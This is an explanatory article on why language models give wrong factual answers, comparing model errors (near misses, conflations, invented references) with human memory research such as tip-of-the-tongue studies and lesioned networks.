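# What a language model's wrong answers reveal about how it stores facts

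## How a language model answers a factual question, and how the answer goes wrong

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it writes an answer fragment by fragment. Unless it has a search tool or a document to draw on, the facts it gets right come from numbers set during training. Its errors follow patterns. For example, a model that misplaces an undersea trench puts it in another ocean, and a model that cannot supply the title of a thesis may invent a plausible one. Researchers use these patterns, much as psychologists use slips of the tongue, as evidence of how the model stores facts and what has failed when it cannot produce one.

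Such errors are usually called "hallucinations", a loose term. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers from 2021 to 2025 with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

### From question to answer

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one position in the text is called a hidden state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes the hidden state as a running total of the token's starting list and everything the layers so far have added.

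Two kinds of component add to the hidden state. Attention carries information from one position to another, so the hidden state at the end of a question can include information about a name in the middle. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time and seem to do much of the fact retrieval. What each component adds depends on the weights, which are numbers (billions of them in most current models) set during training and fixed while the model answers.

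The model converts its last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by probability, adds it to the text and runs the process again. Because the probabilities always sum to one, this produces a token even when the model hasn't stored the relevant fact. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and it appears only if those tokens are picked over names and dates. When the picks are random, the same weights can give a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

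Training has two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. Nobody enters facts, so if the weights come to link the band Oasis with a club in Manchester, they do so because the link made some sentences easier to predict. Post-training then turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, often through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the facts, so it can disturb them.

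A fact here links a subject (Milan) to an answer (Italy) through a relation (country). A model has encoded the fact if its weights hold it. In practice, the sign of this is that the model reproduces the fact in at least one favourable context. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) turns this sign into a formal test.

### Where a fact might sit

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read the feed-forward blocks. Leaving out a constant, a block computes

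output = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + f(x·k₃)v₃ + …

Here x is the incoming hidden state. The block compares x with each key k, which is a list of numbers, and f turns negative matches into zero. Each value v is a list of numbers that makes certain next tokens more likely. When a key matches strongly, the block adds a large amount of its value, which is roughly how a lookup in a key-value store works.

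Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. For each of 160 sampled keys, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers tended to respond to wording, such as a passage ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers tended to respond to topics, such as television shows.

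The values fit the picture less well. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the next word of the passage that most strongly activated its key at most 3.5% of the time. That is well above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but far below what a lookup table would achieve. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the block's top token was not the top token of any single pair. The block's output seems to combine hundreds of pairs, rather than come from one pair that holds one fact, as the word "memory" suggests. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents retrieval as one interpretation of the block.

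Training one part of a network at a time gives better evidence that facts depend on these feed-forward blocks. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught a small model 8,000 facts that were new to it. The model learned 94% of them when only the feed-forward weights could change, and 1% when only the attention weights could change. Other work finds that attention also stores and expresses some facts.

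A hidden state of n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to represent more features (properties such as "is a city" or "is a band") than they have dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, when one feature is active, others register faintly as well.

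Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). One network had to represent five features with only two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so each feature leaks about a third of its strength onto each neighbour. This does little harm when the features are seldom active together.

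Researchers have not settled whether large language models also use superposition. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can happen without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more quantitative test. A toy theory predicts that a model's prediction error is inversely proportional to its width, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. The measured exponent for open-weight models was 0.91. However, the supporting measurements of overlap cover only the output end of those models.

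Even if superposition holds, it predicts that leaks occur but not where they go. The features in the pentagon stood for nothing in particular, so neighbouring features weren't similar in meaning. Leakage could make a model place Milan in Greece only if similar subjects have similar hidden states. Kaplan and colleagues found that they do, at least for place names. Invented names like "Bergadena", spliced from Bergamo and Pasadena, had hidden states with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to those of real cities, compared with 0.45 for random identifiers.

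### One question, four wrong outcomes

One example of a factual question, adapted from Calderon and colleagues, is "Which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club?" The club is in Manchester, and the answer is Oasis. The model outputs for this question below are invented to illustrate the kinds of error.

Suppose the model answers "Happy Mondays", another Manchester band from the scene just before Oasis. This is a near miss, a wrong answer of the right kind that is close to the truth. Near misses can be close in meaning, spelling or number, and models make them even on facts they demonstrably hold. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) report in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* that Mistral-7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when prompted to give factual and precise answers. Under the same instruction, another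 model changed "pentahedron" to "pentagon".

Suppose instead the model answers "The Clash". Sheffield had a Boardwalk too, and the Clash played their first gig there when it was a pub called the Black Swan. The answer is a conflation because it attributes a fact about one club to another. The question is also weak because it names no city, so a generous grader might accept the answer.

A model that named a band called "The Ancoats Lanterns" would be fabricating, since there is no such band. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report a real case in which three chatbots gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, all wrong. Two of the answers also named a university other than Carnegie Mellon, where he earned the degree.

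The last outcome is a right answer that the grader marks wrong. Simhi and colleagues let each model write five tokens and searched them for the exact expected answer. They showed the model worked examples first to encourage short replies, but a model that began "The band that played its first show there was Oasis" would run out of tokens before reaching the name. Calderon and colleagues used a second language model as the grader and had it label separately any answer that was correct at another level of detail, such as "a Britpop group". They left those answers out of the score, along with unattempted and uncheckable ones. The three kinds together made up less than 5% of responses. A study that counts right answers as wrong will find patterns that come from its grading rather than from the model.

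Older counts give a rough idea of the mix of errors in longer answers. For *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) had students mark errors in responses from three 2023 chatbots. Of the errors the students found, 48% were a wrong name, date or similar item that one substitution would fix, and 14% involved something invented. The first category includes both near misses and conflations.

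### What a single wrong answer leaves open

An accuracy score records only that the answer "Happy Mondays" is wrong. The model could have reached that answer in at least five different ways, and each predicts something different about related errors.

A model may answer wrongly because it never learned the fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because a model can't infer them from the rest of its training text. By their analysis, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Such errors should be concentrated among rare facts and persist however the question is worded. If the question is made multiple-choice, with similarly plausible options, the model should do little better than chance. Larger models should also make fewer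 of these errors. In Google's Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest. Finally, the model's answers should vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, gave three different wrong dates.

All three were dates, however. A near miss may reflect other facts the model holds, even when it looks like a half-remembered fact. A model that held only "the Boardwalk was a Manchester club" could answer "Happy Mondays" with no trace of the Oasis fact in its weights.

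A model may also answer wrongly because it learned the fact but failed to recall it. In that case, the right answer should appear when the wording, the surrounding text or the direction of the question changes. For example, a model may correctly name the club where Oasis first played but fail to name Oasis when asked which band first played at that club, a failure known as the reversal curse. It may then pick Oasis from a list after missing the open question. Prompting should help with failures of recall and do almost nothing for missing facts. Simhi and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Adding a line that asked for factual answers corrected between 9% and 51% of errors on facts the models had reliably produced before, and at most 3.2% of errors on facts they had never produced.

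A third possibility is that another fact displaces the right one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, coined the term overshadowing for cases where one part of a question dominates another. A follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), gives the example of a model that answered "Kim Jong Un" when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. If overshadowing is the cause, the wrong answer should be specific and stable, and it should be the right answer to a more common question with much the same words. In models that the group trained from scratch on artificial data, the error rate rose with the logarithm of the frequency ratio between the more common fact and the less common one. It also rose with model size, the opposite of what we would expect if the models lacked the fact. The cause may instead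 be interference, meaning damage from facts with similar representations. Wrong answers should then come from those similar facts even when they are no more common than the right one.

Fine-tuning may cause a model to give a wrong answer to a question it previously answered correctly. Kaplan and colleagues found that accuracy on facts outside the fine-tuning set fell by about 15 percentage points when the set included new facts, but found no such drop when it contained only facts the model already held. They considered three explanations. If fine-tuning merely teaches the model to answer even when it lacks the fact, any unfamiliar facts should do equal harm. If the model is running out of capacity, the harm should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. If new facts interfere with old ones, the harm should fall on subjects that resemble the new ones. For example, teaching the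 model that Bergadena is in Greece should put facts about Milan at risk but not unrelated facts. Their experiments favour interference. Detecting these errors requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which outsiders seldom have.

The remaining explanation is that the model was trained to guess when it doesn't know. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. Even a blind guess at a birthday, with about one chance in 365 of being right, therefore scores better on average than saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune models to such tests are training them to guess. If so, many wrong answers should turn into "I don't know" when the prompt allows that response. Kim and colleagues tested this on two mid-sized models. Errors that no rewording corrected, and that came with no admission of doubt,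 fell from 36% of the initially wrong answers to 4% when one of the prompts invited the model to admit uncertainty. Nearly all of the difference became admissions of doubt. The invitation does not always work, since DeepSeek-V3 answered the birthday question wrongly even though the prompt had asked it to respond only if it knew.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A model may guess because it never stored the fact or because it failed to recall it. Overshadowing could be one way recall fails, and Kaplan and colleagues allow that fine-tuning may impair a model's access to a fact without erasing the fact itself. A single correct answer to a reworded question is good evidence that the model can recall the fact, but even a hundred wrong answers cannot show that the fact is absent, because another rewording might recover it. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their count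 of persistent errors as an upper limit on the number of facts a model cannot recall.

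## What errors reveal about human memory

A person who answers wrongly, like a language model, may lack the fact or may have failed to retrieve it. Someone who cannot name the instrument sailors use to measure angles may know the word "sextant" but be unable to recall it. Psychologists cannot check the brain for the word, so they look at which wrong words come to mind, what the person can still report about the right one, and which hints help. Researchers have since tried several of these methods on language models.

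### Partial recall on the tip of the tongue

In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a person cannot produce a word but feels sure they know it and are close to finding it. Alan Brown's *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (1991) reports that nearly everyone has these states, about once a week and often for proper names. People find the word during the experience about half the time.

Roger Brown and David McNeill published the first systematic study of the tip-of-the-tongue state, *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, in 1966. They read the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism", to 56 students. Students with a word on the tip of the tongue guessed its first letter and number of syllables. They also wrote down any other words that came to mind, sorting them by whether they seemed similar to the missing word in sound or meaning. The experimenters then read out the word,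 and the students said whether it was the one they had been looking for.

This produced 360 tip-of-the-tongue states. In 233 of them, the student recognised the word or had already recalled it, so the experimenters could check the guesses. The definition of "sextant" put nine students in this state. They thought of words close in meaning, such as "compass" and "protractor", and words close in sound, such as "secant", "sextet" and "sexton".

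The students knew a lot about words they could not recall. They gave the right number of syllables 57% of the time and the right first letter about half the time. (The paper reports 57% for the first letter too, but its breakdown comes to 117 out of 233, or 50%.) Of the words students listed as similar in sound to the missing word, 49% began with the same letter, compared with 8% of those they listed as similar in meaning, which Brown and McNeill used as a baseline. Students knew the beginnings and ends of words better than the middles. They also knew more when they were closer to recalling the word. Those who later found it by themselves had guessed its first letter correctly in 62% of cases, compared with 42% for those who only recognised it when they heard it.

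Some of this could be guessing, since many English words share the same few endings. *Within word structure in the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon* (1975) examined 101 partial recalls from 259 undergraduates and concluded that guessing could not explain how well the students recalled common endings.

Brown and McNeill considered two accounts of what was in the students' memories. In the first, the memory holds the definition and a fragment of the word, something like "S _ _ T". The student recognises "sextant" on hearing it because it fits the fragment, but would accept an invented word like "sekrant" just as readily. In the second, the whole word is there but its middle letters are faint, so the student should reject "sekrant". The experimenters never tried invented words, but they favoured the second account because students sometimes found the word with no help, which a single fragment would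 not allow. They also noted that the first account could still explain this if memory held several entries for the same word, either all incomplete in different places or some of them complete, and the student reached a different one on each attempt.

When a person has stored a whole word faintly and can't produce it, the failure is one of recall. The failure is harder to classify when the person has stored only a fragment, because they have encoded part of the word but not enough to produce it. A language model's near miss could likewise come from a full record that the model fails to use or from a partial record.

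Tip-of-the-tongue states belong to a wider group of judgements that psychologists call the feeling of knowing. In experiments from the 1960s, people who had missed a general-knowledge question could predict, better than chance, whether they would pick out the right answer from several options. So people can recognise answers they do not produce. However, the feeling does not prove that a person knows the answer. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, define the state as a feeling about retrieval. In 127 of the 360 states that Brown and McNeill recorded, the student rejected the target word and never came up with another, so no one could tell whether the student had known one.

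### Weak connections or blocked words

Psychologists have proposed two main explanations for why a person cannot recall the word. Deborah Burke and colleagues proposed the transmission deficit hypothesis in 1991, which holds that the person has the meaning in mind, but its connection to the word's sound is too weak to bring the sound to mind as well. On their account, these connections weaken with age and when a person has not used a word for a while. The older blocking hypothesis holds that a similar word prevents recall, as when a person cannot recall "sextant" because they keep thinking of "sextet". Blocking resembles overshadowing in language models, where a model answers a question about a rarer fact with a more common one.

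The two hypotheses make opposite predictions about the effect of hearing a word that sounds like the missing one. It should help recall if the connection is weak, because the shared sounds would strengthen that connection, but hinder recall if similar words block the target.

An experiment by Gregory Jones in 1989 seemed to support blocking. Jones gave people a definition, such as "medieval forerunner of chemistry", and a cue word. People reported more tip-of-the-tongue states when the cue sounded like the target (as "axial" sounds like "alchemy") than when it was unrelated. Meyer and Bock (1992), in *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, pointed out two problems. Jones had not reported correct answers, so the extra states might have come from people who would otherwise have found the word or people who would otherwise have had no idea. Jones had also used different definitions for each kind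 of cue, so one set might have been harder.

Meyer and Bock therefore paired each of 36 definitions with every kind of cue, using different students for each pairing. Among 411 students, cues similar in sound led to 1,013 correct answers, cues similar in meaning to 951 and unrelated cues to 917. In a second experiment, 348 students tried to answer before they saw a cue. After a failed attempt, sound cues led to 108 correct answers, meaning cues to 49 and unrelated cues to 28. Sound cues helped most, but they led to a correct answer after only about 3% of failed attempts, probably because most students had never learned many of these words.

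A third experiment reused Jones's pairing of definitions with kinds of cue, and the advantage reversed. Students now gave 375 correct answers with sound cues and 577 with unrelated ones. The definitions seem to be responsible, because in the second experiment, before any cue appeared, students had given about 40% fewer correct answers to the definitions from Jones's sound group than to those from the unrelated group.

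James and Burke (2000), in *Phonological Priming Effects on Word Retrieval and Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences*, also found that similar sounds help. They had younger and older adults read words aloud before answering general-knowledge questions. When the words shared sounds with an answer, people had fewer tip-of-the-tongue states and gave more correct answers. In all these experiments, though, the experimenters supplied the similar words, so a word that a person keeps returning to unprompted might still partly block the answer.

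The effect of age is less clear. Older adults have more tip-of-the-tongue states, as the transmission deficit hypothesis predicts. But *Impact of knowledge and age on tip-of-the-tongue rates* found that older adults also knew more, and that the difference between age groups disappeared after statistically adjusting for knowledge. People who know more words have more words that they can temporarily fail to recall. Comparisons between small and large language models need the same adjustment, since a model that has encoded more facts can fail to recall more of them.

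In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) test language models by supplying the first token of the right answer, an approach inspired by how sound cues help people remember.

### Separate steps for meaning and sound

Slips of the tongue fall into the same two groups as the words that came to mind for "sextant". A speaker who means to say "cat" may say "dog", which is close in meaning, or "mat", which is close in sound. In models of word production such as Gary Dell's (1986), finding a word's meaning and finding its form are therefore separate steps, as Sok and colleagues note.

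In Dell's model, the idea of a cat activates features such as "furry" and "pet", which activate the words "cat", "dog" and "rat". The model selects the most active word, then selects its sounds. A mistake in selecting the word produces a real word with a related meaning, while a mistake in selecting the sounds produces a similar-sounding word or a string such as "lat" that isn't a word. Activation also runs backwards from sounds to words, so "rat" gets support from both its meaning and its sound. This explains why speakers make mixed errors, such as saying "rat" for "cat", more often than they would if the two steps did not influence each other.

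People with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, make the same kinds of errors much more often when they name pictures. In 1997 Dell and colleagues tried to reproduce the errors of individual patients by weakening the connections in such a model or making its activation fade faster. They applied each change to the whole network, and this was enough to reproduce the errors of a variety of patients. The errors supported a model with two steps, but the model could explain the differences between patients without damage to different steps.

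Other researchers have used errors to locate the failure more precisely. *Tip-of-the-tongue states and lexical access in dementia* (1996) examined the words that people with Alzheimer's disease produced while trying to recall a different word. Healthy adults mostly produce words that sound like the one they are looking for, but the patients' words were almost entirely related to it in meaning. The study concluded that retrieval was failing between the meaning and the word, before the patients reached the word's sounds.

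Semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and objects are, affects specific knowledge first. A patient may call a swan a duck, later just a bird, and later still an animal. The answers become less precise, but the category stays right for a long time. The patient says "bird" because they have lost the knowledge that separates swans from other birds. If facts in a language model's weights can fade in the same way, a wrong answer from the right category is weak evidence that the model still holds the exact fact.

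### Damaging a network on purpose

Researchers who study patients must infer where the damage matters, but they can choose where to damage an artificial network. Hinton and Shallice (1991) did this in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network* to study deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage.

People with deep dyslexia make errors of meaning, such as reading RIVER as "ocean". They also confuse words that look alike, make mistakes with word endings and read concrete words better than abstract ones. In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) ask why virtually every known patient has such a varied set of symptoms. If visual errors came from damage to a visual component and errors of meaning from damage to a semantic one, some patients should make one kind of error without the other.

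Hinton and Shallice trained a small network to turn a word's spelling into a pattern that represented its meaning. The network was recurrent, meaning that its activity looped back through some of the same units several times. It first produced a rough version of the meaning, which the loop then cleaned up until it settled into a stable pattern, called an attractor. Each attractor has a basin, and every rough pattern in that basin ends up at the attractor, as rain falling anywhere in a valley runs to the same river. Training gave each word its own attractor.

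The researchers then damaged the trained network in different places and recorded which words it confused. Sometimes the network produced the meaning of a related word that looked nothing like the right one, as if it had read RIVER as "ocean". It also made many mixed errors, where the two words were similar in both appearance and meaning. Damage near the output, where the network represented meaning, sometimes caused purely visual errors. Damage to almost any part of the network produced the error pattern of deep dyslexia.

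This can happen because of the attractors. Networks tend to turn similar inputs into similar outputs, so words that look alike, such as "cat" and "cot", start with similar rough patterns despite their different meanings. The clean-up loop has to separate them. Damage before the loop moves the starting point, and damage inside it moves the borders between basins. Either can send "cat" to the attractor for "cot", or for a word with a related meaning. McLeod, Plaut and Shallice (2001), in *Connectionist modelling*, trained a network of this kind that reproduced a paradoxical pattern in the errors people make when reading degraded words, and they too traced the pattern to the attractors.

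So the type of error did not reveal where the network was damaged. The location did affect how often the network made each kind of error, but damage to the part that handled meaning could still cause a visual error. Similarly, if a language model answers "Happy Mondays" instead of "Oasis", the similarity between the two bands does not show that the fault lies in the layers that deal with meaning. To locate the fault, researchers have to measure or change something inside the network. The conclusion of the Alzheimer's study calls for the same caution because it assumes that each step produces its own kind of error.

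The 1991 network was tiny, it settled gradually into an answer, and the experimenters damaged it after training. A language model, by contrast, passes each token through its layers in a fixed order, and its errors usually come from training rather than later damage. The experiment shows that inferring location from error type can fail, not that it always does.

The paper also reports that after severe damage, the network could no longer settle on the right meaning but could still pick the right category when given a choice. This resembles the course of semantic dementia. It also means that multiple-choice questions meant to detect recall failures need wrong options that are near misses. If the wrong options come from other categories, a model can choose correctly with only general knowledge left.

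### Human memory tests given to language models

Researchers have also given language models the memory tests that psychologists give to people. Most of these tests place the material in the prompt, and attention lets the model draw on it throughout its answer, whereas a person who has read a list usually cannot look back at it. The results therefore show how a model uses text in its prompt, and are little evidence of how it stores facts in its weights.

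The difference is obvious in digit span, the number of digits someone can repeat in order. People manage about seven. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six open models with up to 50 digits and found almost no errors. Repeating the digits backwards was harder, and the smaller models began to fail after 15 to 20 digits.

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) found that nine models, including GPT-5.4, all repeated 20 digits perfectly. To get errors, the researchers told the models to imitate a person with limited memory. Of the models' resulting wrong answers, 87% had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's wrong answers. The models typically changed only one or two digits in the middle. After one wrong digit, people also got the next one wrong 71% of the time,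 compared with 56% for the models. Because the models were imitating forgetting, these figures are not evidence that models remember the form of a fact after losing its content.

The Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) task tests false memory. People study a list such as "rest, doze, bed, dream, snore", which leaves out the obvious word "sleep". Later, many are sure that "sleep" was on the list. One explanation is that they remember the gist of the list better than its exact words. With the lists that de Langis and colleagues used, people correctly reject the missing word only 30% of the time, while the models rejected it much more often.

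| Model | Unrelated new words correctly rejected | Missing theme words correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 98.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 100% | 100% |

In each family the larger model was better at rejecting the theme words. The smaller Gemma and Llama models made a few errors that look like human false memories. Qwen2 7B made more errors, but it was just as likely to accept an unrelated word as a theme word, so its errors had nothing to do with the theme.

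Model size does not fully explain these errors, however. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of the missing theme words and 5.3% of other new words. Two much smaller models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, rejected every missing theme word. Task wording may matter as much as model size.

A third test is closer to the problem of conflation. In 1974 the psychologist John Anderson had people learn facts such as "The doctor is in the park". The more facts they had learned about the doctor or the park, the longer they took to judge whether a given sentence was one of them. Anderson called this the fan effect, because the facts spread out from each concept like the ribs of a fan. His theory of memory, ACT-R, explains it with a formula for how active a fact becomes. For a fact with two cues, a person and a place,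 it is

activation = B + W(S − ln fan₁) + W(S − ln fan₂)

B depends on the fact itself, S is the maximum strength of a link, and W is the share of attention each cue receives. The fan of a cue is the number of facts that contain it. If the number of facts about the doctor doubles, ln fan₁ rises by 0.69 and each fact about the doctor becomes a little less active.

Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 lists of 32 such facts and asked about both real facts and new combinations of the same people and places. The model was right 99.1% of the time when each person and place appeared in one fact, and 91.5% of the time when each appeared in two. A larger test used invented objects and places. As the number of facts per item rose from one to 20, the share of real facts the model recognised went from 97.0% to 98.8%, but the share of new combinations it wrongly accepted rose from 16.9% to 52.5%.

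The model retained the facts it had read but increasingly accepted false pairings of a familiar object with a familiar place, which is a form of conflation. ACT-R predicts instead that the real facts should become weaker. The results fit better with theories in which a question seems more familiar the more its parts match everything on the list. In both human studies that Cao and colleagues used for comparison, people accepted more false combinations as the fan grew, but in one they also recognised fewer real facts.

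In one test from *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) gave six models a list of birds and asked whether a particular bird was on it. The prompt didn't indicate that a robin is a more typical bird than an ostrich, so any effect of typicality had to come from what the models had learned in pretraining. Two of the models, Mistral and SOLAR, were less likely to correctly answer "absent" for more typical birds. Typicality had no such effect when the bird was on the list, perhaps because the model could find it there.

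This is thin evidence for interference among stored facts. SOLAR's developers built it from Mistral, so the two models are not independent. Roberts and colleagues also caution that the effect may be weak and say they do not know whether it leads models to give wrong answers.

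## What invented references, package names and biographies are made of

A reference to a scientific paper includes the authors, title, year, venue (the journal or conference that published it) and often a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the paper. Researchers can check each part against public databases. A short answer such as "Happy Mondays" is simply wrong, but a false reference may have a real title, two real authors and an impossible page number.

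A model could produce such a mixture in two obvious ways. It may have encoded several real papers in overlapping form, so that parts of one get mixed into another, which is called interference. Or it may have learned only what references in a field look like, and so fill each slot with something likely, such as a common surname, a few fashionable title words and a recent year. Either explanation could also apply to invented software packages and muddled biographies.

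### Accuracy by model size and topic

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models and model variants for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ran from broad to narrow. For example, OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, lists 5.9 million works on education but 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. The models produced 8,913 references.

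An automated service called SourceVerify searched for each reference and compared its fields with the closest match. A matching field received 1 point, a partial match 0.5 or 0.75, an unconfirmed field 0, and a contradicted field −1. The reference's score is the weighted average of these points across the fields the model supplied, with negative averages raised to zero. Title and identifier (such as a DOI) have a weight of 0.25 each, authors 0.20, and year and venue 0.15 each. For example, a reference with the right title, year and venue, the wrong authors and no identifier scores (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.15 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.47. Smith and colleagues then multiplied this score by 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how relevant the paper was to the topic.

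They found that the results roughly follow an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(α log₁₀P + β log₁₀S + γ)

P is the number of weights in the model, in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The constants α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19 are fitted to the data. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula predicts a score of 0.12 for a model with 8 billion weights and 0.62 for one with 405 billion. With a million works, the smaller model would still score only 0.25.

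Smith and colleagues fitted the curve to 16 dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The curve accounts for 60% of the variation in scores across models and topics (R² = 0.599). Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Much of the rest seems to come from differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 on average and Qwen3 8B only 0.05, although the two are the same size.

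The formula's shape comes from the superposition hypothesis. If a network represents facts as nearly random directions in N dimensions, any two directions overlap by about 1/√N, so leakage between facts shrinks as the network grows. The derivation also assumes that a fact's signal grows with its frequency in the training data, and that the model recalls the fact when this signal exceeds the leakage. A few papers are mentioned very often and most very rarely, and the frequency falls roughly as a power of rank. Under these assumptions, the share of papers a model recalls is a power of P times a power of S, and taking logarithms turns that product into the sum inside the brackets.

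The fit is poor evidence for leakage, though. Smith and colleagues chose the S-curve because scores cannot go below 0 or above 1, and they describe their theory as a motivation for the formula, not a derivation of it. A model that stored each paper separately could produce much the same curve if larger models stored more papers and frequently mentioned papers were more likely to be stored. S is also an imprecise measure, because a topic with more works has both more papers to store and more mentions of each one.

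### From templates to corrupted records

At the bottom of the curve, models mostly fill in templates. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, gave nine references for political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971) with different years. It had evidently stored the link between the author and the title, but filled in the year like a blank in a template.

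In the middle of the curve, models often name real papers but get some details wrong. SourceVerify fully verified 72% of the references from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and could not verify 13%. For the 70B model the figures were 63% and 18%, and for the 8B model 30% and 42%. The remaining references had errors or needed a person to judge them, and their share rose from 15% for the largest model to 28% for the smallest.

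The highest-scoring models get most references right, and further gains are small, at least on well-covered topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest overall score, 0.85, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout.

Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B base model. We would expect this if papers that appear more often become retrievable first.

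The middle of the curve is the most relevant to the question of storage, but its scores are the hardest to interpret. A middling score can come from a real paper whose details the model got wrong or from an invented one that resembles something in the database. The service may also fail to confirm some of these real papers. It agreed with human reviewers on 94% of ratings, and all 17 disagreements concerned real papers that it had failed to confirm, each with at least one wrong detail. One of the five researchers co-founded SourceVerify, but only the other four carried out this check.

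### Which fields fail

Language models get some parts of a reference wrong much more often than others. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models generate references on 50 computer science topics in eight citation styles. The style made no measurable difference. Every model got the authors wrong most often. When asked for 15 references at a time, the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-32B, got the authors right in 13% of them, the title in 40%, the year in 41%, the venue in 39% and the DOI in 54%. Only 8% of the references were right in every part.

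*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) seems to contradict this. In 100 references it generated, GPT-4.1 reproduced titles and first authors most readily. It got venues and numbers such as volume and pages right only for much more heavily cited papers, and it hardly learned publication years.

The two findings about authors are compatible if models retain a paper's first author but not the others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, found such a gap in three newer models, which gave the right first author for 91% of papers and the full set of surnames for 80%. When the full set was marked wrong, the most common reason was a shortened list. However, the prompts usually included the first author's name and the models could search the web, so the gap cannot be attributed to memory alone.

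The disagreement about years is harder to explain, but a correct year is weak evidence that a model has stored it. Most papers on a current topic in computer science were published within a few years of one another, so a model will often guess the year correctly, but it will almost never guess an exact DOI.

Rao and Callison-Burch also looked at which errors occur together. The DOI was wrong or missing in 91% of entries with the wrong year and 98% of those with the wrong venue. Missing fields probably explain much of this clustering, since they were far more common than substituted ones. The researchers identify wholesale substitution, in which the model gives the record of a different paper, as one of two types of failure, but only 14 of the 1,372 faulty entries had three or more fields from another source. In 65% of the faulty entries, only one or two fields were wrong.

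### The forms that false references take

When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a method of analysing customers' purchases, it returned a nonexistent paper, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The first words of its title, its journal and two of its authors' surnames came from different real publications. The rest of the title and the numbers were invented. In another case, the model gave the correct title of a real paper, "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention", but invented co-authors and gave the wrong venue.

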